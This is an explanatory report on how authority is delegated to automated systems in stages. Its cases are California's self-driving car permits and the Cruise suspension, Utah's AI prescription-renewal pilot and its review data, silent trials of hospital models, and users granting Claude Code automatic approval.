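Automation can also remove one of the ways that offices discover a bad rule. Caseworkers who have to refuse tenants in person may complain to their manager or accept a bank statement instead of a required signature. The software will do neither unless someone has programmed it to. Caseworkers' discretion can also be unfair, since they may bend rules only for tenants they like. But the office should at least examine why they depart from the rules before treating each departure as an error for the software to eliminate.

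Other faults lie in how decisions are delegated rather than in any single decision. An accurate system may still read bank records it has no good reason to see, give a rejected tenant no explanation, or make people with irregular incomes wait much longer than others.

The office can count some of these faults by defining failure more broadly. It could ask refused tenants whether they understood the reason, or treat a wait of more than two weeks as a failure. But someone must first decide that two weeks is too long.

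The number of cases matters much less for faults of this kind. The council needs many claims to learn whether the software makes mistakes 1% or 0.1% of the time, but it could learn from one tenant without a signature that its rule is unjust. Another 250 refusals that correctly applied that rule would be no reason to give the software more authority.

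## Where has authority been widened in stages, and what happened?

California has widened the authority of self-driving cars in stages for more than a decade, and in October 2023 it took most of that authority back from one company. Utah began a similar experiment in 2026 with software that renews prescriptions. In both states, officials had to decide when a company's evidence was good enough, and they couldn't decide that from a count of errors alone.

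### California's permits for self-driving cars

In California, a company starts by testing its self-driving cars on public roads with a safety driver, who watches the road and can take over. It can then apply for a permit to test without a driver, and later for a deployment permit, which lets the public use the cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants these permits. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

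On 28 April 2026, California's DMV approved rules requiring manufacturers of autonomous vehicles to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Manufacturers must also submit a "structured safety case", an organised argument that their hardware, software and operations are safe.

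A 50,000-mile test proves almost nothing about the risk of deaths. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used for American roads, human drivers would cover that distance without a death 99.95% of the time. They calculated that a test of self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 5,500 times as long. A 50,000-mile test can reveal common faults, such as a car stopping in a junction every few thousand miles. For anything rarer, officials have to judge the safety case.

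### The suspension of Cruise

In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city had asked the commission to make the cars meet safety requirements first and then expand the service incrementally, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). A week after the commission's vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

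On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that she was seriously injured. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision because it clears the road, but the car did not distinguish this collision from a minor one.

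Cruise met the DMV the next day. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* for driverless testing accuses the company of failing to disclose the pullover maneuver at that meeting, and calls the omission itself a danger to the public. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise found that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing all of the video clearly, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging.

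On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately and with no time limit (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). This returned Cruise to the first stage rather than banning it, and the DMV told it how to apply for reinstatement. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to TipRanks' *California DMV suspends driverless testing permit for Cruise, Bloomberg says*.

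The DMV could have suspended the permits the day after the collision, but it took 22 days, partly because it didn't at first know what the car had done. A regulator can't use its power to reduce a system's authority if the company controls the evidence. The DMV was right to treat the omission as seriously as the driving, because a company that leaves out the worst part of an accident gives officials reason to doubt the rest of its safety record.

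Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service. It went back to some driving in other states with people behind the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Passengers could still take a Waymo or an ordinary taxi, which made the suspension much easier to impose than if the city had depended on Cruise.

The 2026 rules give the DMV milder options than suspension. It can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which its cars operate, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. If a company's cars drove badly in fog, for example, the DMV could ban them from driving in fog without restricting the rest of the service. Officials who can only suspend a whole service may wait too long to act because the penalty seems excessive.

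The rules also give officials more information. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that manufacturers must report system failures, collisions and cars that get stuck. The police notices may be the most useful of these, because they don't depend on the company to notice or admit a problem.

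### Utah's AI prescriptions

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a website where people in Utah can renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label on their medicine. The AI checks the label against a national database of dispensed prescriptions, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, and then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. A renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

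Utah law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for companies that want to test a new technology, and it signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. Doctronic's service opened to patients around the start of 2026. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases.

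| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The AI gets decision authority in Phase 2, when the pharmacy receives the prescription before a doctor has seen it. A doctor who disagrees may have to call a patient who has already taken the pills. The monthly sample in Phase 3 would often miss a rare fault. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were unsafe, a 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance.

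The agreement requires doctors to review prescriptions for only 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same figure. Becker's Hospital Review, relaying a report by Politico, described a stricter rule, under which doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The approved list has at least nine classes, so that rule would have required at least 2,250 reviews. The actual rule covers, on average, fewer than two patients for each drug. Even with no failures among the 250 patients, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.2%, and far higher for any drug that only a few of them took.

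Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before Phase 2 begins, so reaching 250 patients doesn't start it automatically. The agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing thresholds. The state therefore has to decide what is good enough after seeing the results, while the company waits for its decision.

### Who reviewed the Utah pilot?

Officials reviewed the pilot before launch. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reports that several medical professionals examined it and suggested many changes, a number of which the state adopted. Doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah also checked the list of drugs and had several removed. The agreement also covers some ethical matters. Patients must be told that they are dealing with an AI and can ask for a human doctor, and Doctronic may not sell their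 data. But the state has not named an ethics committee among the reviewers.

Utah also did not consult its own Medical Licensing Board. The agreement included a promise to share results with the state medical board, yet the licensing board's chair told AP (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members signed a letter calling for its immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

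The state refused the next day. Its officials pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. This was a reasonable answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it didn't explain why the board had no say before the launch.

The weeks that followed suggest the board could have helped. Its members and those of the state's pharmacy board had publicly criticised several drugs on the list. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding safeguards for others. For example, patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. The earlier reviewers had approved these drugs, so a second group of doctors evidently saw risks the first had missed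 or accepted.

The memorandum also proposed changes to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company claimed it could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Officials wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot. Anyone who read the terms before launch could have raised the problem. The agreement itself preserves patients' right to sue, but a patient who read the terms might not have known that.

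The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In its slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*, the state lists an advisory group that includes doctors, researchers and a state legislator, and asks the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. Doctors will therefore have a better chance of influencing later pilots than they had with this one.

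### What should the AI be compared with?

Doctronic's AI relies on records of which drugs pharmacies have dispensed and on what the patient tells it, while a doctor who knows the patient can see laboratory results, blood pressure readings and notes from recent appointments. A patient with failing kidneys may not know that her usual dose has become dangerous, so she may not tell the AI about the problem.

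The state's AI office replies that many ordinary renewals involve little more information. Clinics often approve requests in batches, online doctors prescribe for people they have never met, and Utah's pharmacists can give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The office also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. By one count, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and their alternative to the AI may be going without a drug.

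This is a strong argument against comparing the AI with an ideal doctor, but the 125,000 deaths include people who forget their pills or can't afford them, and easier renewals would do little to help them. The office also concedes that its comparison has limits, because a pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine her, and past records matter most in long-term illness.

The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, rather than require, patients to share their medical records or speak to a doctor. It reasoned that the approved list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, it proposed requiring recent blood tests for patients taking some blood thinners or chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, all of which were on the list. It also named kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a common diabetes drug that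 Doctronic may renew. The list therefore protected patients less than the office assumed, and the case for requiring records is stronger than its recommendation suggests.

### Results from the first five months

The state published early results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The table converts the reported percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

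| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but a second thought renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither thought renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor agreed that this was right | 193 |
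| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The state emphasises that at least one doctor supported 97% of the recommended renewals, and that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement with the AI but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed some of the 655 renewals that the first approved, they might have questioned a few.

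The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something important, they may not have noticed. They also saw its recommendation before they decided, which makes automation bias more likely. The American College of Physicians (2026) told the board that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI is safe to use independently. The College opposes automatic renewals until independent researchers have shown them to be safe, effective and fair. The state has since commissioned an outside evaluation.

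About three months into the pilot, no one had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but officials thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary patients. The state did not yet have solid evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

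On this evidence, the AI is cautious and usually agrees with Doctronic's doctors. That is encouraging for software that recommends renewals, but 22 doubtful renewals in every 1,000 requests are a reason to keep requiring a doctor's approval for now. The company's plans weaken the evidence further. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that it could adjust the AI to approve more cases, and a less cautious version would need a new track record. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

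The pilot was still in Phase 1 seven months after it began. Fierce Healthcare describes a looser Phase 2, in which the company would check 10% of cases. But the agreement requires a check of every case, and the head of the state's AI office would have to approve any change in writing. If he approved the 10% rate, doctors would check about 100 of the next 1,000 patients, and the second gate would provide far less evidence than the public was promised.

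### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals sometimes run new software in shadow mode first, also called a silent trial, in which doctors don't see its output. Utah's agreement has no such stage. In Phase 1, doctors see what the AI recommends, so the state can't learn what they would have decided without it.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a children's hospital in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys have a blockage. The model ranked an infant with a blockage above one without 90% of the time in earlier tests, but only 50% of the time in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the figure rose to between 85% and 91% in two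 further sets of patients.

If the hospital had relied on the first tests, doctors could have received useless predictions about sick infants. The silent trial revealed the fault while nobody was acting on the output.

Many hospitals use predictive software with less checking. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey and found that, among hospitals using such models, 61% had tested their accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias. Those tests could have used old records or taken place after launch, so probably fewer hospitals ran silent trials.

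### AI agents that users approve themselves

AI agents used at work often gain authority without a regulator or a formal approval step. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can have it ask before it edits a file or runs a command, or let it approve its own actions automatically. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

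Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, similar to the move from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This can be sensible for a programmer who knows the code and can undo a bad edit. But people who trusted the agent from the beginning may have been more likely to keep using it, so the figures don't prove that experience increased anyone's trust. They also don't show that users had good evidence for their trust.

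The table compares this informal arrangement with the two state programmes.

| | Who grants more authority | Condition | How it can be taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's cars | State agencies | A minimum mileage and a safety case | The DMV restricts or suspends a permit |
| Utah's prescriptions | The state's AI office | A minimum number of patients and a judgment that the AI is safe | The office changes or ends the agreement |
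| Claude Code | The user | None | The user turns off automatic approval |

A programmer who uses Claude Code on her own project bears most of the risk, so it is reasonable to let her decide how much it can do without her approval. This is no longer reasonable if the benefits office connects an agent to its payment system, because a caseworker tired of approving each step could give the agent authority that affects tenants. The office should not let caseworkers change which steps need approval.

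An outside authority is useful mainly because it can refuse a company that wants to move faster. A fixed number of miles or patients is less useful than it looks, because both states chose numbers too small to reveal rare harms, but it does prevent a company from skipping a stage after a good first week.

Only California has had to take authority back from a system that was already acting without a person. Utah slightly reduced its system's authority by removing one drug from the list, but doctors were still approving every renewal at the time. In Phase 3, thousands of patients might rely on the AI for their medicines, and the agreement sets no error rate that would return it to an earlier phase. Doctronic says it has more than 100 doctors in Utah. Before Phase 2 begins, the state could suspend automatic renewals for a day to find out whether those doctors can handle the requests.
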